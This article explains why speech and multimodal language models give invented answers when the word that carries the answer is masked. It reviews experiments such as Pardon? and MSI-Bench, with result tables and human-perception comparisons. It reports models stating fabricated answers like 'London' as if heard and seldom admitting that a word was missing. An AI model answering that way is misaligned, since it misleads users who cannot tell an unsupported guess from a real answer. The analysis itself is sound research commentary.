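# Why speech and multimodal models invent answers when the decisive cue is missing from the input

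## What is a decisive cue, and what should a model do when it is gone?

Speech language models, also called speech LLMs or large audio-language models, take audio directly, usually with a written question, and reply in text or speech. They are used in voice assistants, live translation and spoken question answering. Researchers mostly test them on recordings that contain the answer. A smaller and mostly recent body of work studies recordings that don't, including some that contained the answer until a single word was removed.

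*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one speaker says "I really like Miami, which city do you like the most?" and a second replies "Boston is my favorite city." Asked in writing which city the second speaker likes the most, four models (the open models Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5) all answered Boston. They still answered Boston when the researchers put noise over the word "you" in the first speaker's question, so the presence of noise was not enough to change their answers. Then the researchers put the noise over "Boston" instead and left the rest of the recording alone. Audio Flamingo 3 answered Miami, which the first speaker had mentioned, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered Michigan, which is not a city, GPT-4o answered Paris and Gemini 2.5 answered London.

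The same four models did better on a near-identical recording about food, in which the second speaker says "I like steak the most." When noise covered "steak", none of them named a dish. Audio Flamingo 3 replied that the audio does not mention the favorite food, DeSTA2.5-Audio that the clip was too short to tell, GPT-4o that it could not determine the answer from the information provided, and Gemini 2.5 that the food was not identifiable. These replies are much better than answering "London", but none of them mentions the noise or asks for the word to be repeated. DeSTA2.5-Audio's explanation is also wrong, because the clip was long enough when "steak" was audible.

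A decisive cue is a part of the input without which a careful human could not answer the question. "Boston" and "steak" are both decisive cues. Which part is decisive depends on the question. If the question had been about the first speaker's taste, "Miami" would have been decisive and the noise over "Boston" would have been harmless. Masking means replacing a chosen stretch of a recording with noise, silence or other sound while leaving the rest intact. A fabricated answer, such as Paris or London, is a specific answer to a question that the input does not settle, stated as if it did. Huang and colleagues picked the two recordings as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often models fabricate answers, though most of the seven models in the full experiment seldom flagged the missing cue. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

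### How a recording becomes an answer

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a design that most of these systems share. A speech encoder turns the recording's waveform, a long list of numbers, into a sequence of vectors that represent the sound. An adapter then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text, often shortening the sequence because speech produces far more data points than the same words in writing. The system places the adapted speech vectors alongside the vectors for the written question, and the language model computes one text token, a word or a piece of a word, from the whole sequence. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats this until the reply is complete. In the survey's notation, the model represents p(text | speech, text), the probability of an output text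 given the speech and the written instruction.

Developers typically train the encoder and the language model separately, then train the adapter from scratch to connect them, sometimes adjusting the language model as well. The language model, which writes the answer, has therefore usually learned most of what it knows from text.

Noise that masks a word is also turned into vectors, so the language model still receives input where "Boston" was. The model also has to produce a token at every step, and "I could not hear the city" and "Miami" compete on probability as possible continuations. Nothing in the basic design checks whether the recording contains the answer before the model produces its first token. A model can learn to behave as if there were such a check, but it has to be trained to do so.

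In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers from the transcript alone. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade made from the recogniser Whisper-medium and the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alongside Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a speech language model from the same Qwen family. Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. Its drawbacks are delay, errors that accumulate from one stage to the next, and the loss of everything the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, which sarcasm often depends on. The transcript may also leave out a burst of noise. If the recogniser writes "is my favorite city" with nothing in front, the text model at least receives a broken sentence, but if the recogniser fills in a plausible city, nothing in the transcript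 shows that the word was a guess.

### Answerability belongs to the input

Huang and colleagues define answerability with a function A(x), which equals 1 (answerable) if the audio x holds enough information for a human listener to determine the correct answer y, and 0 (unanswerable) if essential information is missing. For each question, they construct one recording of each kind and keep the correct answer the same, so the recordings differ mainly in whether the decisive cue is present.

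Under this definition, whether a question is answerable doesn't depend on the model. A question about a clear recording is still answerable if the model fails to understand it, and a question about a word covered by noise is still unanswerable if the model correctly says "Boston". *Pardon?* gives no credit for a specific answer to a masked recording, even a correct one. This seems correct, though it may look harsh, because a model that guesses "Boston" correctly this time can wrongly guess "London" the next.

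Huang and colleagues concede that the decisive cue is hard to find in arbitrary speech, so as a shortcut they mask the words of the known correct answer. This would fail wherever a speaker repeats the answer or makes it obvious in some other way, because the question could still be answered from the rest of the recording. They report that human listeners verified the masked recordings, which is the right safeguard.

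Masked recordings are also easy to confuse with several other kinds of trouble. The table applies each to the Boston recording.

| State of the cue | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded but recoverable | Traffic runs under "Boston", but a listener can still make it out | Answer "Boston" |
| Masked | Noise replaces "Boston" altogether | Say that the city was inaudible, or ask for it again |
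| Never in the recording | The question is how long the second speaker has lived in Boston | Say that the recording does not cover this |
| Whole input missing | The audio file failed to load | Say that no recording arrived |

Most work on the reliability of speech models concerns degraded audio. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests audio models in real-world acoustic scenarios. In such tests the correct answer stays the same, and a model scores well by finding it despite the interference. The noise over "you" in the Boston example also leaves the answer recoverable, so a model that responds "Could you repeat that?" commits an over-refusal, meaning that it abstains on a question the input does answer. Once the cue is gone, however, a model shouldn't keep trying to find the answer, so a good score on noisy speech is weak evidence of how it will handle masked speech.

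Questions whose answer was never in the recording come in several forms. Nesterenko and colleagues sort them by cause: the recording never mentions the entity in question, or mentions it but not the attribute, or never establishes something that the question presupposes, or has nothing to do with the question. They regard the two middle cases as the most dangerous, because the recording then shares enough vocabulary with the question to make a plausible answer easy to compose. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, add questions that no sound could settle, such as the color of a barking dog. (They also test multiple-choice questions from which they have deleted the correct option. There the audio does hold the answer, and the fault lies in the list of options.)

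Whether a cue is masked or absent affects what the user should do next. If noise covered the name of a city, asking the speaker again will recover it, but replaying or repeating the recording won't help if the speaker never named one. Audio Flamingo 3's reply that the audio does not mention the food avoids a fabricated answer, but it describes a masked cue as absent, so a user who believed it would not think to ask again.

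When the whole input is missing, there is no cue, and any answer about the content has to come from the question and the model's training. Researchers sometimes withhold the audio or image deliberately and measure the share of questions a model still gets right, called the no-input accuracy. A high value means that much of the test score requires no listening or looking. A mirage is a description of, or an answer about, an image that nobody supplied, given without any sign of doubt.

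### When filling a gap is legitimate

Listeners should sometimes supply what the sound does not contain, and people do it constantly. Warren, in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city", cut out the first "s" of "legislatures" and spliced in a cough. He also removed slivers of the neighboring sounds, which might have given the "s" away. Of 20 students, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing, and the one who reported a missing sound picked the wrong one. None of them could say where the cough had occurred. Colleagues who knew about the splice still heard the "s". This is called the phonemic restoration effect (a phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another).

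People, too, are less likely to notice that speech is missing when noise replaces it than when silence does. In *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* (1971), Warren and Obusek counted the responses in which a listener both located the interruption and recognised that it had replaced speech. They found 1 such response out of 560 when the interruption was a cough, tone or buzz, and 24 out of 80 when it was silence.

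The students' restoration of "legislatures" was harmless because, as Warren points out, no other sound in that position would have made an English word. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing*, which uses the same technique, contrasts noise in the middle of "abracadabra", which leaves one candidate, with noise before "-ask", which leaves "mask", "task" and others for listeners to choose between based on their expectations. Sometimes only one candidate fits even when a whole word is missing. Acoustics Today (2018) describes listeners correctly filling in words that noise had masked completely.

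When the input leaves two candidates, people can still hear just one of them. Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, replaced the one sound that distinguishes "faster" from "factor" with noise and played the result to patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients heard one word or the other, never a blend. For words played in isolation, they reported whichever member of a pair they had heard earlier in the session on about 76% of trials. Activity in a frontal language area before the missing sound was due helped to predict which word they would report. Human listeners, then, also give confident answers that the sound does not support. This is a reason to define answerability by what a careful person would judge the input to determine, not by how sure a listener feels.

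A line of probability theory shows what separates these cases. For any candidate word w,

P(w | audio, context) ∝ P(audio | w) × P(w | context).

The first factor is what the sound contributes. The second is the prior, which is what a listener or a model expects before consulting the sound, based on the question, the surrounding words and past experience. Noise that replaces a word completely is about equally likely whichever word it replaced, although its length gives a little information. The first factor is therefore nearly the same for every candidate and drops out, leaving only the prior. For "legislatures", the rest of the word concentrates almost all of the prior on one candidate, and filling the gap is legitimate because the input as a whole still determines the answer. For "[noise] is my favorite city", the prior is spread over every city that people like, and the top candidate ranks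 first for reasons unconnected with this speaker.

Context can sometimes restore a missing name, too. If the second speaker had added that she grew up there, within sight of the Eiffel Tower, a careful listener could justifiably supply "Paris". Answerability is a matter of degree, and treating it as yes-or-no simplifies the borderline cases, but the Boston recording is not one of them. A human listener would probably also notice that something was missing. Cooper, Tye-Murray and Eady found in *Acoustical cues to the reconstruction of missing words in speech perception* that intonation at the start of an utterance can reveal whether its first word is missing.

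### What counts as an acceptable response

When a cue is masked, the best response is usually conversational repair, which means saying what was not heard or asking for it again. For example, "I couldn't make out the city, could you repeat it?" lets the speaker know which word to supply. Huang and colleagues give a repair 1 point. A reply that doesn't ask a question but blames the missing audio for the failure to answer also earns the full point. This is sensible because a model can't ask the speakers in a recording of a past meeting to repeat themselves.

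Abstention is the broader category of declining to answer because the input does not settle the question. A bare "I don't know" is an abstention and earns half a point under the same scoring rules. It misleads nobody but leaves the user to work out what went wrong. On a strict reading of the rules, GPT-4o's reply about steak would also earn half a point. But when the cue was never in the recording, the best available response is to abstain and explain why, because no repetition will reveal the dog's color.

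A guess marked as a guess is acceptable too, and sometimes more useful than either. "The name is covered by noise; it might be Boston" gives a person who knows the speaker something to confirm. Researchers score such replies differently. Nesterenko and colleagues put hedged answers in a separate category, whereas *Pardon?* gives zero for any guess and full marks for naming the missing audio, and does not specify how to score a reply that does both.

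An unmarked guess is worse than all of these because the user can't tell that it is a guess. With the recording intact, Audio Flamingo 3 answered "The second speaker likes Boston the most." With the word masked, it answered "The second speaker likes Miami the most." Only the city differs, so a user who has not heard the recording has no warning that the second answer is unsupported. A repair takes one more exchange and an abstention leaves the question unanswered, but in both cases the user knows the answer is still missing. After an unmarked guess, the user sees no reason to have the speaker repeat the word, which would be a simple fix. The same guess could do far less damage if it were marked as one.

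## What do speech models do when the word that carries the answer is masked?

The Boston and steak recordings illustrate an experiment on 2,000 questions that Huang and colleagues published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. For each question, they prepared three recordings: the original, a copy with the answer masked, and a copy with an unimportant word masked. They tested seven models on all three.

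### Making the recordings

To remove the answer, the researchers aligned the text of the known correct answer with the audio to find when its words start and end. In the main experiment, they replaced exactly that stretch of audio with white noise, without changing the timing of the rest.

Noise might disrupt a model whichever word it covers, so as a control the researchers also masked a function word (a determiner, preposition, auxiliary, conjunction, pronoun or particle) in each recording. The speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the recording, and the language-processing program spaCy labelled each word's part of speech. The researchers then picked one function word at random and covered it with noise in the same way. In the Boston recording, the word was "you".

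This control is a little rough, because losing a particle such as "not" can reverse an answer. The selection also seems to have been wrong at least once, since the noise covers "favorite", an adjective, in the control for the steak recording. Huang and colleagues don't say how many human listeners verified the recordings or how often the listeners disagreed.

The test uses all 1,000 conversational questions from What Do You Like? (WDYL) and a random sample of 1,000 from SLUE-SQA-5, a larger collection with longer utterances and harder acoustic conditions. The human check matters more for SLUE-SQA-5 because an answer is more likely to recur in a long recording.

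### The prompt, the judge and the scores

Five of the models are open (Qwen2-Audio, Baichuan-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3) and two are closed (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5). Each received the instruction "Please answer the question based on the audio", followed by the written question. The researchers kept the prompt neutral so that any repair would reflect the models' default behavior. The same models might do better if told that part of the recording could be missing.

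GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, also graded the replies, including its own. For each reply to a masked recording, it received the question, the masked context and a note that the decisive information was missing. It gave 1 point for a repair, half a point for a generic refusal and 0 for anything else. Huang and colleagues don't report comparing its scores with human ones, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

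They summarise the results in three numbers:

- C is the accuracy on answerable audio, averaged over the original recordings and the controls. A request to repeat something counts as a wrong answer here.
- R is the average score on the recordings with the answer masked.
- EAR, short for Evaluability Awareness and Repair, combines them as EAR = 2CR/(C + R).

This formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. A model that always claimed to hear nothing would have an R of 100% and a C of 0%, so its ordinary average would be 50% but its EAR would be 0. A model that always answered, and was always correct when the cue was present, would also get an EAR of 0.

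C pools the originals and the controls, so it doesn't directly show how much the harmless noise lowered accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 on WDYL, the drop must have been tiny. Its C was 99.5%, so even if it answered every original correctly, it also answered at least 99% of the controls correctly. This also suggests that the rough choice of control words had little effect on accuracy on WDYL. No model came close to 99.5% on SLUE-SQA-5, so C doesn't provide similar evidence for the longer recordings.

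### The results, and what R leaves out

The table gives the three numbers for each model, in percent. The range in the last column of each half is calculated from R, as explained below.

| Model | WDYL: C | R | EAR | Replies scored 0 | SLUE-SQA-5: C | R | EAR | Replies scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 24.6–62.3 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 79.8–89.9 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 93.8–96.9 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 94.0–97.0 |
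| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98.0–99.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 89.2–94.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 71.6–85.8 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 44.6–72.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 87.6–93.8 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 77.2–88.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 49.2–74.6 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 27.6–63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 0–37.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 | 77.6–88.8 |

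(For Baichuan-Omni on WDYL, the preprint prints an EAR of 5.0, but the formula gives 5.9.)

High accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't guarantee that a speech model will report a missing word. On WDYL, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the answerable recordings correctly but had an R of only 1.0%. Audio Flamingo 3 had the best accuracy of the open models and an R of 6.2%. Gemini 2.5 was clearly the best model both at answering and at handling the masked recordings.

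However, R combines full repairs with refusals, which earn half a point, so it isn't the share of masked recordings that a model handled well. An R of 20% could mean that a model repaired 20% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, or that it said "I don't know" 40% of the time and never mentioned the audio. These two cases pose quite different risks to a user.

The possible range is easy to work out. Let a be the share of repairs, b the share of generic refusals and z the share of replies scored 0. Then a + b + z = 1 and R = a + b/2. If the model never gave a generic refusal, b is 0 and z = 1 − R. If it never gave a repair, a is 0 and z = 1 − 2R. When R is below 50%, the true share of zeros must lie between 1 − 2R and 1 − R. (Above 50%, the lower limit is simply 0.)

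This means that between 77.6 and 88.8% of Gemini 2.5's replies on SLUE-SQA-5 scored 0, as did at least 98% of Qwen2.5-Omni's on WDYL. The lower limit is well above half in nine of the fourteen combinations of model and dataset. The range for GPT-4o on SLUE-SQA-5 is much wider, from 27.6 to 63.8%, so R doesn't show whether GPT-4o usually declined.

A score of 0 doesn't always mean that the model fabricated an answer, because off-topic replies, empty outputs and garbled text also get 0. The true rate of fabrication could therefore be below even the lower limit. A separate count of specific wrong answers would have removed this doubt, but the preprint doesn't give one.

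For some models, the accuracy figures help distinguish fabricated answers from garbage output. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the answerable WDYL recordings correctly and scored 0 on at least 98.0% of the masked ones. So on at least 75.3% of the questions (77.3 + 98.0 − 100), it gave the right answer when the word was audible and neither refused nor asked for clarification when the word was masked. A model that performs so well on the intact recordings is unlikely to produce garbage on nearly all of the masked ones, so fabrication is by far the most plausible explanation. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 on SLUE-SQA-5 gives an overlap of at least 43.3%.

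Qwen2-Audio needs the opposite reading. It had the second-highest R on WDYL, 37.7%, but it answered only 5.5% of the answerable recordings correctly. A model that fails on nearly everything may well decline for reasons unconnected with the mask. One possibility is that it took questions about likes and dislikes to be about itself, since the judge's instructions list "I don't have personal preferences" as an example of a failed answer to an intact recording. If it replied like this to the masked recordings as well, the judge could have counted the reply as a generic refusal and awarded half a point. Whatever the reason, this R is not evidence that Qwen2-Audio notices missing words. (On questions whose answer was never spoken, Nesterenko and colleagues found that it fabricated answers 92.5% of the time.)

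### Are longer recordings harder?

Huang and colleagues conclude that models show higher R and EAR on WDYL than on SLUE-SQA-5, and that longer, acoustically complex recordings make it harder to recognise that a question has become unanswerable. Their figures don't support this as a general claim. R was higher on SLUE-SQA-5 for four of the seven models (Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and GPT-4o) and nearly the same on both datasets for Baichuan-Omni.

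The average R across all seven models is higher on WDYL (21.5%) than on SLUE-SQA-5 (15.0%), but only because of Gemini 2.5, which scored 63.0% on WDYL and 11.2% on SLUE-SQA-5. Without it, the averages are 14.6% on WDYL and 15.6% on SLUE-SQA-5. EAR isn't generally higher on WDYL either, since four of the five open models scored clearly higher on SLUE-SQA-5.

The length of the recordings might explain Gemini's collapse, but if length and difficult acoustics were a general obstacle, we would expect GPT-4o to do worse too. The two datasets also contain different kinds of questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. A more informative test would place the same short exchange inside recordings of different lengths and mask the same word each time.

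R may have risen for the other four models because they say "I can't tell" more often whenever a recording is difficult, with or without a mask. That would also lower C, and all four were much less accurate on SLUE-SQA-5 when the answer was present (GPT-4o's C fell from 91.5% to 43.8%, for instance). The preprint doesn't report how often models declined to answer the intact recordings, so this explanation is a guess, but it seems at least as plausible as the idea that they noticed missing words better in harder audio.

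The low accuracy also makes it harder to argue that repair, rather than robustness, is the main problem. The argument is convincing on WDYL, where six of the seven models answered at least 70% of the answerable recordings correctly and five of those six had an R below 30%. On SLUE-SQA-5, however, GPT-4o had a C of 43.8% and an R of 36.2%, so ordinary comprehension was nearly as large a problem as repair.

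### Other masks and a different prompt

A dropped connection can also silence a word, and in a busy room another voice may cover it. Huang and colleagues repeated the WDYL test with silence, background music and overlapping speakers in place of white noise. EAR changed with the type of mask, especially for the models that were better at repair, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

No single type of mask was easiest for every model to detect. A change in the mask that made a large difference to one model could leave another almost unaffected. The researchers take this as a sign that models use different acoustic cues to detect a gap, so a developer can't assume that a model which reports dropouts will also report a word lost under music. People are more uniform, at least in Warren and Obusek's experiment, where listeners noticed silent gaps far more often than filled ones.

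Widening the mask had a clearer effect. When the researchers extended the noise beyond the answer on both sides, EAR improved substantially for most models because they initiated repair more often. The researchers suggest that models often miss a gap of exactly one word but detect a wider one more easily. If so, the models have some capacity for repair that the main experiment seldom triggers.

Two other factors may contribute. A wider mask also removes neighboring words, so the rest of the sentence gives less support for any particular guess. A mask that follows the computed word boundaries exactly may leave traces of the word, since speech sounds run into each other and alignment is never perfect. If some narrow masks left the answer faintly audible, correct replies in those cases came from the audio rather than from guessing. The human check makes this unlikely to be common, but counting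 how many of the replies scored 0 contained the correct word would be an easy test.

The researchers also tried asking each model to transcribe the recording first and then answer from its transcript, since a gap in the transcript should show that a word is missing before the model answers. The effect was small and uneven. Baichuan-Omni and DeSTA2.5-Audio improved modestly, while several other models barely changed or got slightly worse. According to Huang and colleagues, models may still try to answer after transcribing, or give a generic refusal.

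They infer that the lack of repair can't be due solely to insufficient instructions. That is a fair conclusion about the one prompt, but not about prompting in general. Asking for a transcript doesn't tell the model that a word may be missing or that it may decline to answer, and a model can fill the gap in the transcript just as easily as in the answer. It would have been useful to see whether the invented word already appeared in the transcripts.

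### Masking a growing share of the recording

In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) masked a fixed share of each recording instead of a chosen word. They masked 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the recording in randomly scattered chunks. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that writes out its reasoning, and asked both models to reason step by step before answering. The questions came from three benchmarks. SAKURA asks about animals, languages, emotions and speakers' gender, while MMAU and MMAR cover speech, music and other sounds.

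Both models were fairly stable with up to 60% of the recording masked and failed badly beyond that, whereas in *Pardon?* the loss of a single word was enough to produce confident nonsense. These results are compatible because the proportion of audio lost is a poor measure of whether a question can still be answered. A dog that barks throughout a recording is still recognisable after 60% of the sound has gone, so the model ought to keep answering. "Boston" is only one of sixteen words in its recording, but removing it leaves the model nothing to answer from.

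This stability has limits. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, tested Qwen2.5-Omni, its successor Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on the same three benchmarks, silencing random 100-millisecond chunks. With the 40% and 60% masks taken together, accuracy was 2.8 to 17.2 percentage points lower than on clean recordings, depending on the model and benchmark. The largest loss was for Qwen3-Omni on MMAR.

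At 100% the recording is silent, and no question about the audio has a legitimate answer. The same study measured how often the unmodified models still picked an option in multiple-choice questions about these recordings. It also tested them on recordings mixed with white noise a hundred times as powerful as the original sound (a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB), where a correct answer is very unlikely but not always impossible.

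| Model | Benchmark | Answered under silence (%) | Answered under extreme noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | 59.1 | 32.4 |
| | MMAU | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| | MMAR | 35.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | SAKURA | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| | MMAU | 39.1 | 27.7 |
| | MMAR | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SAKURA | 100 | 100 |
| | MMAU | 100 | 100 |
| | MMAR | 100 | 100 |

Audio Flamingo 3 answered every question in the silence condition. The two Qwen models often declined to answer. The newer one declined more often, but it is also much larger (30 billion parameters against 7 billion), so the difference may not reflect progress over time. Both Qwen models answered more often under silence than under extreme noise, the reverse of what the human experiments might suggest.

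Qwen2.5-Omni is the most useful comparison with *Pardon?*. It declined roughly a quarter to two thirds of the questions when the whole recording was silent, but almost none on WDYL when noise covered one word. The formats differ, and a list of options may encourage or discourage guessing, but the contrast fits the finding that a wider mask leads to more repair. A model that can report hearing nothing can still fail to mention a half-second gap.

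The models' written reasoning in the 2025 study shows a similar pattern. A separate language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the reasoning about an altered recording matched the reasoning about the intact one. For Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU, the average was 4.41 with 20% of the audio masked and 3.65 with all of it masked, so the model described silence in much the same terms as the real recording. Mousavi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni frequently reported hearing no signal, and its reasoning about silenced animal recordings averaged only 2.35. On MMAU, however, its average under silence was 3.39, not far below that of Audio Flamingo 3. The rating measures fabrication only indirectly, because a model that invents a completely different sound gets a low score, just like a model that truthfully reports silence.

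The same researchers also masked either the speech or the background sound throughout a recording and asked questions that required both. Both models based more of their reasoning on the sound that remained, and their answers got worse. The answers worsened more when the background was masked than when the speech was. The researchers suspect that models can invent missing details more easily from spoken words than from background sounds.

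### What is known about models from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the one-word masking experiment on a model released in 2026. The values of C, R and EAR come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and five open models of the same period or earlier, so they can't be assumed to hold for the voice assistants now on sale. Huang and colleagues also tested only single questions, whereas a deployed assistant may get a chance to correct itself later in the conversation.

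The closest evidence on newer systems comes from *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthesized conversations between several people and an assistant. In 96 of the English conversations, the fact needed for the answer occurs only in background speech, while someone else is talking over it. The researchers mixed each conversation at seven levels, from a background 8 decibels louder than the foreground to one 8 decibels quieter. They measured how often a model recovered the fact and, when it didn't, how often its reply acknowledged the failure.

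Three paid listeners did the same task, which gives a rough measure of how often the facts could be heard at each level. They recovered 98.5% of the facts at the loudest level and 15.5% at the quietest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on this task, recovered 62.5% and 15.6%. It therefore missed many facts that people could hear at the loudest level, while the quietest audio was usually too faint for people or the model to recover the fact.

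Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted 44.4% of its misses at the loudest level and 6.2% at the quietest, whereas a careful listener would admit to missing something more often as the speech got fainter. Combined with its miss rates, these figures imply that the share of all conversations in which it neither recovered the fact nor admitted missing it rose from about 21% to about 79%. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 admitted between 42% and 56% of its misses at every level. GPT Audio 1.5 went from 23.3% to 10.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

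So at least one leading model of 2026 still rarely reports that a fact is missing in the hardest conditions, and another does so about half the time. These figures aren't comparable with R, because the fact is covered by other speech instead of removed, and the model also has to work out which of several voices matters. They also appear to conflict with the finding that a larger gap produces more repair. This is probably because a wide mask leaves an obvious hole in the sentence, whereas a faint voice under a loud one leaves the audio filled with fluent speech from the wrong person.

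Some of the wrong answers are facts the foreground speaker stated. Across the three models, the share of replies that gave the foreground speaker's fact instead of the background speaker's rose from 6.9% at the loudest level to 18.4% at the quietest. Audio Flamingo 3 made a similar substitution when it answered "Miami" in the Boston example.

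## Where do the invented answers come from?

When noise covered "Boston", the models gave answers such as Miami, Paris and London. The simplest explanation is that each model gave the answer that the question and the rest of the conversation had already made likely. The sound of the word normally corrects such an expectation, but here the noise had covered it.

### An uncorrected prior

As explained earlier, noise that replaces a word completely leaves only the prior. In symbols, with y as a candidate answer and the context as the question together with the rest of the recording,

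P(y | context, mask) = P(y | context).

A perfect reasoner would learn exactly as much about the city from the masked recording as from a transcript with a blank in it.

A perfect reasoner would also see that no single city is very probable, but a model's reply may not show this. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 20% and London 15%, and spreads the rest thinly over other cities. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, produces "Paris" every time. Huang and colleagues ran the open models either greedily or at a temperature of 0.1, which raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales them to sum to 1. At that temperature, Paris would beat London by (0.20/0.15)^10, or about 18 to 1. With either setting, the user would almost always read "Paris" with no sign of doubt, even though the model's own probabilities imply an 80% chance that it is wrong.

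Miami fits this explanation because the first speaker had just mentioned it. Paris and London were not in the recording, but they are among the first cities anyone would think of. Huang and colleagues also attribute the guesses to earlier context or prior world knowledge. Michigan fits less well, since it isn't a city. World knowledge can also produce impossible answers. Nesterenko and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio, when asked a question its recording didn't answer, named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521. Gutenberg died in 1468, but his is the name most closely associated with early printing.

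This reading is an inference from the outputs. Huang and colleagues don't report the probabilities behind the replies, or two tests that would help check it: giving each model a written transcript with a blank in place of the city, and changing "Boston" to "Chicago" before masking it. If the guess comes from the prior, it should be the same in all of these cases. If it changes with the hidden word, the mask must not be removing all of the sound.

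The prior also predicts only which answer a model will give if it gives one. In the steak recording, the first speaker mentions pasta just as the other recording mentions Miami, yet none of the four models answered "pasta". The wording of the reply may matter. A reply that starts with "The second speaker likes" almost has to continue with a name, whereas one that starts with "The second speaker's favorite food is" can still end with "not mentioned in the audio", as Audio Flamingo 3's did. But Gemini 2.5 started with "the second speaker's favorite city is" and still ended with London, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

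### Guessing a masked word from its context

An older experiment with speech recognisers comes close to the missing transcript test. In *Looking Enhances Listening*, Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze (2020) used 40,000 spoken captions for photographs. They replaced every occurrence of the 100 most common nouns with half a second of silence or white noise, in both the training and test data. Because the gaps were all the same length, they gave no hint of how long the missing word was. The recogniser still wrote the correct noun 46.0% of the time with silence and 43.3% with white noise.

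The researchers then trained a language model on text alone and asked it to predict the same words from the correct text so far. It was right 34% of the time. When they counted only the cases in which it predicted one of the masked words, its accuracy rose to 45%, about the same as the recogniser's. This restriction is meant to make the comparison fair, because the recogniser had learned that a gap always stands for a word from the list. But it also raises the language model's score by dropping some of its worst predictions, so the close match is partly due to this way of counting. Still, the recogniser did about as well with the gapped audio as the language model did with no audio, which is what the equation above predicts.

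The wrong guesses tended to be common words. When one speaker said "A dog wearing a collar jumping from a platform", the recogniser replaced "dog" with "woman", and the text-only model replaced it with "man". Both words occur often in the captions.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave some recognisers the photograph along with the speech, and recovery of the silenced nouns rose from 46.0% to 57.8%. When they supplied the wrong photograph at test time, recovery fell to about 26% (calculated from the relative drop they report), far below the 46.0% without a photograph. This is stronger evidence than the list of cities, because the researchers changed the context and the answers changed with it.

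These recognisers were trained to guess, since every gap in the training data came with the right word as the target. A year earlier, in *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions* (2019), the same three researchers had silenced words only at test time, in a different collection of spoken descriptions. Silencing 6.27% of the words, all of them nouns, raised the plain recogniser's word error rate from 25.1% to 33.5%. That increase of 8.4 points is larger than the share of words silenced, so the gaps seem to have damaged the transcription of neighbouring words too. Photographs didn't help to fill the gaps. The 2019 experiment doesn't show what the recogniser put in them, but the contrast suggests that the ability to fill a gap plausibly comes partly from the training examples.

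### How much can models answer without any audio?

Researchers usually measure the strength of the prior in current speech language models by no-input accuracy. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and the larger MMAU-Pro. The models received only the question and its options, without the audio. On average, they kept 60 to 72% of the accuracy they had with audio.

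This range makes the prior look stronger than it is, because some answers will be correct by chance. A program that picks options at random scores about 25% with or without audio, so by this measure it "keeps" 100% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both scores:

share kept above chance = (none − chance) / (full − chance).

On MMAU, this gives (44.6 − 25.0) / (68.6 − 25.0), or about 45%. The table shows percentages averaged over the eight models. The last column is calculated from the others.

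| Benchmark | Full audio | No audio | Chance | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 60.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72.1 | 42 |

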